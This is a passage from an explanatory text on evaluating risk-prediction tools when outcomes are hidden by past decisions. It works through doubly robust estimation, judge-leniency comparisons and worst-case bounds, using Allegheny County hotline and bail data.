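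Take the 100 type A families, of which the county investigated 90. Suppose the propensity model is right at 0.9 but the outcome model guesses 0.4, when the true baseline risk is 0.6. Each investigated family gets a φ of 0.4. Among the ten screened-out families, the six with another report get 0.4 + 0.6/0.1 = 6.4 each, and the four without one get 0.4 − 0.4/0.1 = −3.6 each. These values make no sense as probabilities for single families, but their average is correct:

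(90 × 0.4 + 6 × 6.4 + 4 × (−3.6)) / 100 = 0.6

Now suppose the outcome model correctly predicts 0.6, but the propensity model wrongly predicts 0.5. The corrections are +0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each of the six families and −0.6/0.5 = −1.2 for each of the four. These add up to 4.8 and −4.8, so they cancel and the estimate is still 0.6. With the same wrong propensity, weighting alone would give an estimate of 0.12.

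If both models are wrong, so is the estimate. For example, a guess of 0.4 with a propensity of 0.5 gives 0.44. But the error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it shrinks quickly as they improve. A better guess of 0.55 with a better propensity of 0.88 gives 0.592.

The same values of φ give the measures of accuracy. The true positive rate is the sum of φ over flagged cases divided by the sum of φ over all cases. Precision is the average φ among flagged cases. A calibration check compares the average φ within a band of scores with the scores in that band.

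### What the tests found for simulated cases and hotline calls

Coston and colleagues first compared the tests on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew both potential outcomes. Without treatment, 40% of the cases would have ended badly. Treatment cut each case's risk by 90%. Overall, 55% of cases received treatment, and riskier cases were more likely to receive it. The recorded rate of bad outcomes was therefore 17%.

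The recorded-risk model did better than the baseline-risk model when tested against recorded outcomes, but worse when tested against the true values of Y(0). The doubly robust test came closest to the true results. The difference between the models was much smaller in a version where treatment only halved the risk.

The researchers also tried adding the treatment decision to the recorded-risk model as a predictor, but the model still severely underestimated the baseline risk of treated cases. Adding the decision helps only if the analyst sets it to "no intervention" when calculating the scores.

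This simulation shows that the doubly robust test works when its assumptions hold, because the researchers generated the data to satisfy them. They also used outcome and propensity models of the correct mathematical form, which no one can guarantee with real data.

The evaluation on real data used the Allegheny County calls and the two re-referral models described earlier. Both risk models and the propensity model were fitted with random forests, which average many decision trees. The conclusions about the two risk models depended on which test was used.

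| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of all calls | The recorded-risk model ranks calls better, and the baseline-risk model seems to overstate risk |
| Screened-out calls only | The two models perform about equally well |
| Doubly robust estimate | The baseline-risk model ranks calls better and is well calibrated, while the recorded-risk model understates risk |

The recorded-risk model performs much worse on the third test than on the second, which suggests that it does badly on the calls the county investigated. An agency that relied on either of the simpler tests would have had no reason to reject the model.

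Nobody can check the doubly robust result against the true Y(0) for real calls. The test is also not fully independent of the baseline-risk model, because it used that model's scores as m(X). If workers had acted on signs of danger missing from the data, the model and the test would probably both have understated risk.

The earlier comparison with foster placements does not rely on the doubly robust test. In that comparison, the baseline-risk model caught 73% of the placed children, while the other model caught roughly half. The baseline-risk model also did better at every other cutoff, and its lead was larger for families that the county offered services.

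As a related check, the researchers used the two re-referral models to predict placements and services among investigated calls. The table gives the AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Later decision | Recorded-risk model | Baseline-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Placement in foster care | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Acceptance for services | 0.40 | 0.63 |

An AUC of 0.40 means the recorded-risk model tended to give lower scores to the families that workers chose to help than to other families, as one would expect if the help prevented further calls.

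These checks measure the models against the workers' judgment, so a model could score highly by reproducing the workers' mistakes. Both models also used the call screeners' ratings of risk and danger as inputs, which made some agreement with later decisions likely. That can't explain the gap between the models, because both had the same inputs. But placement and services happen after an investigation, so an AUC of 0.62 for predicting them is only indirect evidence about children whose calls the county closes.

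### When the file leaves something out

The doubly robust estimate can be far from the truth even if both models fit the records perfectly. In the earlier bail example, a judge released 60 of 100 defendants with identical files, and 6 of the 60 missed court. The outcome model therefore gives each defendant a 0.1 risk of missing court, and the propensity model gives a 0.4 probability of detention. Each of the 40 detained defendants gets a φ of 0.1. Among those released, the six who missed court each get 0.1 + 0.9/0.6 = 1.6, and the other 54 each get 0.1 − 0.1/0.6, or about −0.07. The average over all 100 is 10%, but the true baseline risk is 22%.

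A score of 10% for these defendants would pass the calibration check. Double robustness protects against poor use of the facts on file, but the judge in this example acted on a fact that isn't in the file. Collecting more cases of the same kind would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer without correcting it.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, simulated this problem by adding an unrecorded factor that affected both the outcome and whether anyone observed it. All the methods they compared, including doubly robust ones, became more biased as the factor's influence grew. Their own method was among the best when the influence was mild or moderate, but every method performed poorly when the influence was strong.

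They mainly wanted to predict how well a model will work in a new place before anyone there has recorded outcomes, as when a county adopts a tool built elsewhere. Their version of the doubly robust estimate also reweights cases to match the new population. They tested it on records from American intensive care units, using one hospital's patients to predict a model's error at three hospitals with a different mix of age, race or ethnicity. With simulated outcomes, their estimate was the least biased at all three. Methods that corrected only for the missing outcomes, or only for the different patients, could be misleading. Their method also requires that people with the same recorded facts face the same risk in both places. For a hotline, that assumption could fail if one county's schools report families more readily than another's.

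The best way to guard against unrecorded information is to study officials who decide from documents, and to obtain those documents. Imai and colleagues did this in Utah, obtaining the files judges use to make the first bail decision. They used a language model to turn the arresting officers' sworn statements into numbers, then fitted a neural network designed to estimate causal effects, so that they could include the statements in a doubly robust estimate.

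This makes unconfoundedness far more plausible than it would be for a live hearing. The assumption still requires the language model to capture whatever the judge noticed in the text, and it could fail if a judge remembers a defendant from an earlier case. A court that holds live hearings could not adopt the approach just by collecting paperwork.

### Facts on file that the score cannot use

Sometimes the old data contain everything relevant, but the score can't use all of it. Allegheny County records its hotline calls, for example, but its case-management software could not analyse speech quickly enough to include the caller's words in a score. There were also other reasons to leave the call out, because staff need a model they can interpret, and the score is meant to show long-term risk while the worker judges the immediate danger from the call. An agency may also refuse to use race in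 a score even if it suspects that race influenced past decisions.

Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) study this problem in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*. Runtime is when the software calculates the score. Let V be the facts available at runtime and Z the facts available only in the old data. Unconfoundedness holds given V and Z together but fails given V alone.

Analysts commonly drop Z and fit a model to the cases that received the baseline decision, which can produce wrong scores. Suppose types A and B differ only in what the caller alleged, and the software can't use the allegation. All 200 families must then receive the same score. If the county screened out every call, 80 of them would have another report, so their average baseline risk is 40%. But only 24 of the 100 families the county did screen out had another report, so the usual method would give everyone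 a score of 24%.

The solution is to use Z while building the model and then average over it:

E[Y(0) | V] = E[ E[Y | V, Z, D=0] | V ]

First, the analyst uses the allegation to estimate a risk of 60% for type A and 20% for type B. A second model, fitted to all 200 families, then predicts these estimates from V alone, giving 40%. In the doubly robust version, the second model predicts φ instead of the first-stage estimates, which reduces the effect of first-stage errors. The software needs only V to compute the finished score for an official.

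In one simulation with 500 facts, 400 of them available at runtime, the average squared error was 16.6 for the usual method, 12.3 for the two-stage method and 11.1 for its doubly robust version. But with random forests, the usual method was the most accurate when the hidden facts had little influence on decisions, because it requires less estimation.

They also tried the methods on more than 30,000 Allegheny calls, treating race and the allegations as Z. The target was Y(1), whether the county would offer a family services if it investigated. In a doubly robust test, the mean squared error was 0.290 for the usual method, 0.249 for the two-stage method and 0.248 for the doubly robust version. The improvement is statistically clear, but none of the models was accurate, since giving every family a score of 50% produces an error of 0.25 for a yes-or-no outcome.

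*Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* deals with a gap that the analyst knows about and can fill from old data, but its method doesn't help with facts that nobody recorded. A later paper, *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026), extends the idea to prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the outcome with a chosen probability. The later paper lists its untestable assumptions as a limitation.

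### Learning from cases where experts agree

Reweighting and doubly robust estimates also fail without overlap. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using officials' agreement to fill in missing outcomes. The analyst first fits a model that predicts the decision, which is on record for every case. Where the model gives a probability near 1 that officials would make the decision that hides the outcome, the analyst fills in the outcome that the officials presumably expected. For a defendant whom almost any judge would detain, the analyst records a failure. On the hotline, where placement is visible only after an investigation, the analyst records "no placement" for calls that workers almost always screen out.

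The researchers tried this on 83,311 Allegheny County referrals from 2010 to 2014, using the first referral for each child. They filled in "no placement" wherever the predicted chance of an investigation was below 5%. This did not change overall accuracy, probably because few referrals were that certain to be screened out.

They then altered the data to create more agreement. In this version, workers investigated a call only if the original model had put the chance of investigation above 90%, and every child whose call they screened out was safe from placement. A model trained only on investigated calls now gave many of the safe children high scores, and filling in the outcomes corrected this. The improvement did not show up in a test on investigated calls alone, only in one that included the filled-in outcomes, which were correct because the researchers had made them so. In a real county,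 agreeing with workers would raise a model's score on the same test whether or not the workers were right.

Agreement between workers is also hard to measure when only one worker assesses each call. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate it indirectly. They fit a model of workers' decisions and calculate how each prediction would change if one worker's past cases counted for more or less. They do not count a confident prediction as agreement if it depends heavily on one or two workers, because it may reflect those workers' habits rather than a consensus. This can happen, for instance, when the same worker takes all the night calls.

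De-Arteaga and colleagues also use agreement among workers to make up for placement being a narrow outcome. A parent's history of drug abuse, for example, may justify a home visit even when the child is unlikely to be removed. In the hotline data, they found cases that workers consistently treated as high-risk but that a model trained on placement did not. Training on the workers' decisions in these cases, and on recorded placements in the others, made the model significantly more precise at identifying such high-risk cases.

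The method assumes that agreement among workers is a sign that they are right. Workers may agree because of their expertise or because they share a false belief or a prejudice, and the records don't show which. Because the method uses only near-certain decisions, it would reproduce a bias so strong that workers almost always made the same decision about one group, but not a bias that made them only somewhat more likely to investigate that group.

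Researchers can also ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for hospital patients whose chance of recovery nobody can observe because of an earlier treatment decision. It uses ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is certain and experts' guesses where it isn't. The guesses may be wrong, but unlike past decisions, they are direct estimates of the missing outcome.

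### Filling in outcomes for jailed defendants

Anyone who builds a bail model has to decide how to handle the defendants who stayed in jail, even if only by leaving them out. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) tested how much this choice matters. They used 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020 to predict failure to appear. They treated the outcome as unknown if the judge denied bail, the defendant had not paid it in full, or something else, such as a bond ending early, typically meant that the defendant was in jail.

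They compared five ways of handling these cases. The right-hand column shows each one applied to the 100 defendants with identical files, whose true baseline risk is 22%.

| Treatment of jailed defendants | Assumption | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome | They would have come to court if released | 6% |
| Record a failure to appear | They would have missed court if released | 46% |
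| Leave them out | They are like a random sample of all defendants | 10% |
| Leave them out and reweight the rest | The file holds everything relevant, and everyone had some chance of release | 10% |
| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants | Defendants with similar files behave alike | 6% or 10% |

The last method gives 6% if each jailed defendant receives the most common outcome among similar people, and 10% if each receives the average.

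Steging and Zbiegień trained three kinds of model with each method: logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. How the methods handled jailed defendants affected the predictions more than the kind of model did. It also changed which facts the models relied on, although the main charge and the type of lawyer were always among the three most important for XGBoost.

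Accuracy on released defendants, the only cases where predictions could be checked, did not help in choosing between the methods. All 15 combinations of method and model scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on a correlation coefficient that runs from −100 to 100, where 0 means no relation between prediction and outcome. Even models that made clearly different predictions were about equally accurate on these cases.

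Reweighting gave almost the same results as leaving the jailed defendants out. Judges' choices could still have distorted the data, because reweighting changes how much each type of defendant counts but not the failure rate within a type. That is why both methods give 10% in the example. Coston and colleagues also saw no benefit from reweighting the hotline data to train their baseline-risk model, and they suggest that a flexible model with plenty of data doesn't need reweighting.

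The Pennsylvania data also lacked much of what judges see in bail reports, so unconfoundedness is less plausible there than in Utah. Steging and Zbiegień consider the first two methods in the table questionable for making predictions, but suggest their estimates could serve as lower and upper limits. For the 100 defendants, those limits are 6% and 46%.

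## Using lenient and strict judges to test predictions

One judge's records don't show what the defendants that judge jailed would have done if released. But a more lenient judge in the same courthouse may have released similar defendants, whose behaviour after release is on record. If cases are assigned at random, two judges who each hear many cases see much the same mix of defendants, even in traits missing from the file, such as gang tattoos or nervous behaviour. A lasting difference between the two judges' results must therefore come from the judges.

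The leniency comparison relies on such differences. It groups defendants by the judge who heard the case instead of by the decision, so it doesn't need unconfoundedness. Economists call the identity of the judge an instrumental variable, or instrument, meaning that it affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2026) traces the design to a 2006 study by Kling. Researchers have since used it to study doctors, patent examiners and prosecutors. They have also used it to measure discrimination, for example in New York City in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020).

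### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a simple way to test a score with this design. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss a court date. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 9 miss one.

The analyst supposes that the court had also jailed the 30 highest-scoring people among the 90 whom the lenient judge released. Those 30 include 12 of the 18 who missed court, leaving 6 among the other 60.

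| Out of 100 defendants | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Lenient judge, then the score jails 30 more | 60 | 6 |
| Strict judge | 60 | 9 |

With the same number of people in jail, using the score results in 6 missed court dates, compared with 9 under the strict judge. The calculation doesn't use the outcomes of the ten people the lenient judge jailed. It only moves people from release to jail, and a jailed defendant can't miss court, so the analyst knows the result of every move. The strict judge may have relied on unrecorded information, but this doesn't bias the count, because the 9 missed dates actually happened.

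Contraction can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. A court that wanted to release 95 of every 100 defendants would learn nothing from these two judges about the last five it released. The records also contain no outcomes for any type of defendant whom every judge jails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* tries to fill that gap by using judges' agreement.

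The method also needs many cases. If each judge hears only 100, a difference of three missed court dates could easily be due to chance. Each judge would have to hear about 600 cases before a difference of three per 100 cases was twice its standard error, the usual measure of how much such a difference varies by chance.

### Whom New York's stricter judges jailed

Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to New York City. They started with about 1.46 million cases from November 2008 to November 2013 and dropped those that never reached a release decision, such as arrests that ended with a ticket. This left 758,027 defendants. The researchers set aside 203,338 of these cases for a final check and used 443,751 to build a model and the other 110,938 to test it.

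The model uses boosted decision trees, as XGBoost does, to predict failure to appear from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. It doesn't use race. A local non-profit gave the judges a recommendation based on six items, such as whether the defendant had a phone and a local address, so the study compares the model with judges who already had some statistical help.

Judges released 73.6% of all defendants. They also released 48.5% of the 1% whom the model rated riskiest, and those people did badly.

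| After release | All released defendants | Released defendants among the riskiest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date | 15.2% | 56.3% |
| New arrest | 25.8% | 62.7% |
| New arrest for murder, rape or robbery | 1.9% | 4.8% |

The model had predicted a 62.6% risk of missing court for the riskiest 1%, somewhat more than the 56.3% observed. Even so, the judges had clearly not picked out a safe subgroup to release. Either they failed to see how risky these people were, or they knew and thought that even a high risk didn't justify jail.

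Comparing lenient and strict judges can help separate the two. If judges rank defendants correctly and differ only in how much risk they tolerate, a stricter judge should first jail the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release. Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency and examined which additional defendants the stricter groups jailed.

The second most lenient group could have made all its additional detentions by jailing everyone in the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only 33.2% of them came from there. The rest were lower-risk defendants from across the whole range, and the stricter groups followed the same pattern. A higher tolerance for risk can't explain this, because a judge who tolerates high risk has even less reason to jail low-risk people.

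The researchers then ran a version of contraction. They started with the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges released and simulated jailing more of them, highest predicted risk first.

| Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges | Increase in jailing rate | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| What stricter judges achieved | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Jailing by score, to match the judges' fall | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
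| Jailing by score, to match the judges' increase | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

The stricter judges jailed about twice as many additional people as necessary to achieve their result. This is the study's best evidence that a score could improve on judges, because it doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved.

### Simulating a court that follows the score

A court that relied on the score from the start would also release some of the people whom judges now jail. To simulate this, Kleinberg and colleagues assigned each jailed defendant the outcome rate of released defendants with similar recorded facts. They took these rates from a separate part of the data so that the model couldn't benefit from its own errors. They then ranked everyone by predicted risk and, in the simulation, released people starting with the lowest risk.

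Out of 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed 264 and released 736, of whom about 112 missed court. If the court released the same number of people, missed court dates would fall by 24.7%, to about 84. If it instead accepted the same number of missed dates, it could jail about 42% fewer people, reducing the number jailed to about 153.

These much-quoted figures come from simulations in which the score decides every case. Kleinberg and colleagues say they don't propose such a policy. They say courts would surely use a score as an aid, and judges may not follow it. The figures show how much room there is for better ranking, but a court that merely showed its judges the score could gain much less, or nothing.

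The simulation also assumes unconfoundedness, which contraction did not require. If jailed defendants are riskier than their files suggest, the simulated court releases people who will miss court more often than the researchers assumed. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the simulation assuming that unrecorded information mattered a great deal, and they found qualitatively similar gains even at fairly extreme values of its assumed effect. Together with the contraction results, this makes it unlikely that unrecorded information accounts for the whole gain, but it doesn't settle how large the gain is.

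They also trained the model on an earlier period and tested it on a later one, as a court would have to. They ran other checks to address limits on jail space and the fact that judges who set cash bail must also guess what a defendant can pay. A model trained to predict missed court dates also reduced new arrests of every kind, including arrests for violent crimes. A standard logistic regression improved on the judges' decisions too, but boosted trees produced a 25% larger gain.

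The researchers repeated the analysis on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Most of these counties are in states where judges consider public safety as well as flight, so the model predicted whether a person would either miss a court date or be arrested again. In the 2017 working paper, the simulated court reduced these failures by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jailed 24.5% fewer people with the same rate of failures. These gains are smaller than in New York, and the evidence for them is weaker because the researchers couldn't use contraction on the national data and had to rely on filled-in outcomes alone.

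### Whether judges' extra information helps them

Judges see things that aren't in the file, which might improve their decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a second model to predict the judge's decision instead of the defendant's behavior. This model, which they call the predicted judge, learns how judges typically respond to a given charge and record, but it has no data on the defendant's manner or appearance.

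Suppose judges release 80% of defendants with files like that of Daniel, the 22-year-old arrested for shoplifting in the earlier example. The predicted judge gives Daniel a score of 0.8 and releases him before anyone with a 0.7. A real judge might jail him because he seemed evasive at the hearing. The predicted judge did much better than real judges, which suggests that such impressions are not a good guide to risk.

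The researchers conclude that whatever makes judges depart from their usual pattern adds more noise than information. The cause could be a judge's mood or a striking detail that the judge gives too much weight. They call this evidence suggestive. The predicted judge also averages over many judges, which cancels out individual quirks, so its success doesn't show that every judge's impressions are worthless.

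The economist Ashesh Rambachan has looked for prediction mistakes by individual judges. His test looks for decisions that accurate predictions could not explain, even if the judge knew more than the file shows and no matter how much risk the judge was willing to accept.

Suppose a judge hears 100 defendants over 40, jails 40 and releases 60, of whom 6 miss court. A more lenient colleague hears 100 similar defendants and releases 90, of whom 12 miss court. Even if the ten people the colleague jailed would all have missed court, at most 22 of the 100 would have done so if everyone had been released. The same limit applies to the first judge's similar defendants. Six of those released missed court, so at most 16 of the 40 jailed, or 40%, would have done so.

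Now suppose half of the young defendants the first judge releases miss court. The judge is then jailing older people whose average risk is at most 40% and releasing young people whose average risk is 50%. Jailing some of those young people instead of the same number of older ones would reduce missed dates without jailing more people. The judge could still argue that a missed date matters less when the defendant is young, but couldn't claim to have ranked defendants correctly by risk.

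Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's finding that at least 32% of the judges might find machine learning helpful in their bail decisions. The true share could be higher because missing outcomes can hide real mistakes as well as explain apparent ones. In the example, the judge would have passed the test if 35% of the young defendants had missed court, even if only 20% of the jailed older defendants would have done so. Rambachan's paper considers only whether released defendants return to court, not the harm that jail does to defendants.

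Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used the design to study judges who see a score's recommendation and may override it. They compared the judges' overrides with what the score alone would have achieved. Most judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, but a minority did better. Those few judges seem to have useful information that the score lacks, which an average over all judges would hide. A rule against overrides would prevent the majority's mistakes but would also prevent the minority from improving on the score.

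### Objections about assignment and skill

In New York, whichever judge is working in the courtroom at the time hears the case. Assignment is therefore not random, and judges who work different shifts or boroughs see different defendants. To account for this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. They used the 577 such combinations that had at least five judges. These covered 56.5% of their cases and averaged 909 cases and about 13 judges each.

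Within these groups, defendants' recorded characteristics appeared to be unrelated to how lenient the judge was, as expected if cases were assigned by chance. It would be surprising if cases were sorted by unrecorded traits such as tattoos or demeanour but not by charge or criminal record. Still, the check can't rule this out. A lawyer might delay a client's hearing until a lenient judge was on duty, for reasons that aren't in the data.

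The design also assumes that judges affect court appearance only through the choice between release and jail, an assumption economists call the exclusion restriction. Kolesár and colleagues note that it fails if judges make other decisions that affect the outcome, such as setting probation terms or fees. In bail, the most obvious examples are electronic monitoring and the amount of cash bail. If the strict judge also attaches tougher conditions to the 60 releases, the 9 missed dates reflect those conditions as well as the choice of whom to release. This bias would make the strict judge look better at choosing and the score look worse.

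The lenient judge's skill is harder to deal with. Contraction applies the score only to people the lenient judge released, so it leaves out the ten whom that judge jailed. Suppose that all ten would have missed court and that the judge could tell this only from their behaviour at the hearing, which the score doesn't use. If the score alone were used to choose 40 of the 100 defendants to jail, four of the ten might be jailed by luck and the other six released. The other 36 people jailed would come from the remaining 90, compared with 30 under contraction. If the additional six included one who would have missed court, five of the people released from that group would still miss court. The total would be 11, which is worse than the strict judge's 9.

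So contraction tests a combination, in which a lenient judge first jails a few people and a score then chooses whom else to jail. That may be close to how a court would use a score. To draw conclusions about the score alone, we have to assume that lenient judges aren't unusually good at spotting danger, and Kleinberg and colleagues present evidence that they aren't. A natural check is to compare released defendants with the same predicted risk. If lenient judges have this skill, the defendants they release should miss court less often than those released by other judges.

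### Judges who disagree about who is risky

Economists usually use this design to estimate the average effect of a decision on the people for whom the choice of judge makes a difference. Interpreting the estimate this way requires monotonicity, which means that if one judge would release a defendant, every judge who is more lenient on average would too. In effect, all judges must rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their threshold for release. This assumption may fail, because a strict judge might release some defendants whom a more lenient judge would detain.

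Kolesár and colleagues call monotonicity a stringent requirement and give reasons to doubt that it holds. Judges may differ in skill or in what they care about. Statistical tests frequently reject monotonicity, as do data from judicial panels, where several judges rule on the same case and their disagreements are visible.

Contraction doesn't depend on monotonicity. Suppose the strict judge would release five of the ten people the lenient judge jails. To release 60 people in total, the strict judge must then jail 35 of the 90 people the lenient judge releases, not 30. The comparison of 6 missed court dates with 9 still holds, because both numbers count what people did after release in similar caseloads.

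If judges rank defendants' risk differently, that affects claims about whom strict judges jail "in addition". Researchers never see two New York judges decide the same case, so they can compare only the shares of each type of defendant that different judges jail. If strict judges jail some low-risk people whom lenient judges would release, and release some high-risk people whom lenient judges would jail, the shares show only the net result. The finding that a third of the additional detentions came from the riskiest 12% is best read as a net figure. Such disagreement would still count against the judges, since they can't all be right if they rank the same defendants in different orders.

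Kolesár and colleagues, who first released their paper in December 2025, prove a more general result. They ask what would happen under a new release policy and work out the range of answers that the data allow. Assuming monotonicity doesn't narrow that range if researchers already know one of the two potential outcomes, as they do for misconduct before trial, which only released defendants can commit. Nor does it narrow the range for policies that push judges strongly enough towards release. In these cases, they write, the debate over monotonicity is "somewhat of a red herring".

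The outcome does depend on how the policy works. If the court in the contraction example gave all its cases to the lenient judge, it would expect 18 missed dates per 100 defendants, a figure it can read directly from the records. If it instead told the strict judge to release 90 defendants per 100 instead of 60, the total could be anywhere from 9 to 28, depending on which 30 additional people that judge chose. It would be 9 if the additional 30 all came to court. It would be 28 if the ten people the lenient judge jailed would all have missed court and the strict judge released everyone who would miss court.

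Kolesár and colleagues found the same contrast in real data. They considered a quota that would make the stricter 90% of New York judges release as large a share of defendants as the most lenient 10%. Random assignment and the exclusion restriction alone gave no information about how the newly released people would behave, because the stricter judges might choose only people whom no judge had released before. They then used panel data from São Paulo to limit how often judges could plausibly disagree, which made the results informative. This assumes that New York bail judges disagree about as often as Brazilian judges on panels.

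They also examined a policy of releasing everyone. For this policy, the data suggest, without any assumption about disagreement, that the people released would have higher rates of misconduct than those whom judges already release. New York's judges therefore tell risky defendants from safe ones to some extent, even if Kleinberg and colleagues are right that a score does it better.

### Building a score from several judges' decisions

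Contraction tests a score that already exists. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, ask whether differences between judges can also help to build one. Let Z be the judge who hears the case, with each judge represented by a number. Under an additional condition, they show that baseline risk is

E[Y(0) | X] = Cov((1 − D) · Y, Z | X) / Cov(1 − D, Z | X)

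Cov is covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. The product (1 − D) · Y is 1 only for a defendant who was released and then missed court. With two judges, the formula reduces to the difference between their rates of missed court dates, counted over all the defendants each judge heard, divided by the difference between their release rates.

For the lenient and strict judges above, supposing that all their defendants have identical files, this gives

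(0.18 − 0.09) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.30

The lenient judge released 30 more people than the strict judge and had 9 more missed court dates, so the formula gives a risk of 30%, which is taken as the average for all 100 defendants. That average can't be right in this case, because it means 30 of the 100 would miss court if released. Only 18 of the 90 people the lenient judge released did so, and the other 12 would have to come from the ten people in jail.

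The formula requires that, among people with the same recorded facts, the difference between the judges' release rates is unrelated to risk. It fails here because these judges violate that condition. The condition is unlikely to hold if both judges can partly recognise danger. They will agree on the safest and the most dangerous defendants, so the people they disagree about won't be typical of everyone.

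Chen and colleagues prove that their formula is correct only when this condition holds, and they call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong. When the condition fails, the data can only narrow each defendant's risk to a range. For that situation, they offer a method that trains a model to do as well as possible in the worst case within the range. This method did better than the alternatives in their numerical experiments.

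They also say that the exclusion restriction holds automatically for selective labels, because the decision and the true outcome together determine what the records show. This is correct as long as release means the same thing whichever judge orders it. If one judge releases people on a promise and another on $5,000 bail, a defendant has a different outcome under each kind of release, and the difficulty Kolesár and colleagues raised applies again.

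### What the design would need at a hotline

Hotline workers also differ in how often they intervene, so in principle the same comparison could test a screening score. Calls would have to go to workers by rotation or to whoever is free. A large county should make enough screening decisions for the test, since Allegheny County makes nearly 30,000 a year.

Rotation works only among people on the same shift. A worker who takes night calls probably hears more from police and hospitals and less from teachers, so an analyst would have to compare workers within the same hours and days, as the New York study did with courtrooms. The analyst would also have to leave out referrals that the law requires the county to investigate, because no worker can be lenient about them.

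Shared decisions weaken the design further. A supervisor who advises many call screeners, as in Allegheny County, may even out the differences between them. Where teams decide together, as in Douglas County, Colorado, one team may handle all of a day's cases. The analyst can then only compare days, and the team's members may change too little from day to day to create much variation.

A call screener also helps create the file by deciding what to ask, how to classify the allegation and how to rate the danger, whereas a judge doesn't write the defendant's criminal record. Two screeners who took the same call might enter different facts, so a score that uses those facts would depend on who answered. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool largely avoids this because it doesn't use the allegation.

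When the outcome is re-referral, contraction can only partly test the score. Suppose a lenient worker closes 60 of 100 calls, and 15 of those families have another report within six months. The score selects 20 of the 60 for investigation, including 9 of the 15, so 6 of the remaining 40 have another report. If a stricter worker also closes 40 calls and 8 of those families have another report, the score is better at choosing which calls to close. But an investigation doesn't rule out another report the way jail rules out a missed court date. The 9 families may be reported again even if they are investigated, and we can't tell from the lenient worker's records how many would be, because that worker closed their calls.

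Placement in foster care fits the method better if the analyst reverses the method and starts with the worker who investigates the most calls, because the county sees this outcome only after it investigates. Suppose this worker investigates 60 of 100 calls, each about one child, and 9 of the children enter care. The analyst then treats the 20 investigated calls with the lowest scores as if the county had closed them. If one of those 20 children entered care, using the score would find 8 such children in 40 investigations. A colleague who also investigates 40 calls but finds only 6 does worse than the score.

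This version tests what the Allegheny tool predicts, placement if the county investigates. It doesn't assume that the file contains everything the workers knew. The exclusion restriction is also more plausible than in bail, because hotline staff don't decide whether a child enters care and the county doesn't show investigators the score. Kolesár and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Doyle that used the leniency design in child protection, but it compared investigators, who become involved only after someone has screened the call in.

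## Bounds when decision-makers knew more than the file shows

When officials knew things the file leaves out and a leniency comparison isn't possible, an analyst can't work out a single figure for baseline risk but can still use the records to put bounds on it.

Of the 100 defendants with identical files, a judge released 60 and held 40. Six of those released missed court. Baseline risk is therefore between 6%, if none of the 40 would have missed court, and 46%, if all of them would have. The economist Charles Manski began publishing on such worst-case bounds in 1989. They require no assumption about why the judge held anyone. The gap between them always equals the share of cases in which officials intervened, here 40 points, so collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't narrow it.

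In the New York data described earlier, judges held about 26% of defendants, and about 11% of all defendants were released and then missed a court date. If judges had released everyone, between 11% and 38% would have missed one.

The bounds are much wider for the type A families in the hotline example. The county screened out only 10 of the 100, and six of those had another report, so type A's baseline risk could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. For type B, with only 10 investigations, the range is 18% to 28%. Because the ranges overlap, either type could be riskier.

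The analyst can narrow the bounds only by making assumptions. A judge who tries to jail the most dangerous people has probably held people who are riskier, on average, than those released. The analyst might assume this and also cap how much riskier the detained people can be.

| Assumption about the 40 people held | Their failure rate | Rate for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 6% to 46% |
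| One to five times as risky as those released | 10% to 50% | 10% to 26% |
| One to three times as risky | 10% to 30% | 10% to 18% |
| Equally risky (unconfoundedness) | 10% | 10% |

In this example, the true figures are 40% for the people held and 22% for everyone. The cap of three times gives a narrower range, but the true figures fall outside it, and no one could detect the mistake from the court's records.

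### Where the limit comes from

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They start from the difference in baseline risk between people with the same file on whom officials did and did not intervene:

δ(X) = E[Y(0) | X, D=1] − E[Y(0) | X, D=0]

If m(X) is the rate of bad outcomes among people who received the baseline decision and π(X) is the propensity, then

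E[Y(0) | X] = m(X) + π(X) · δ(X)

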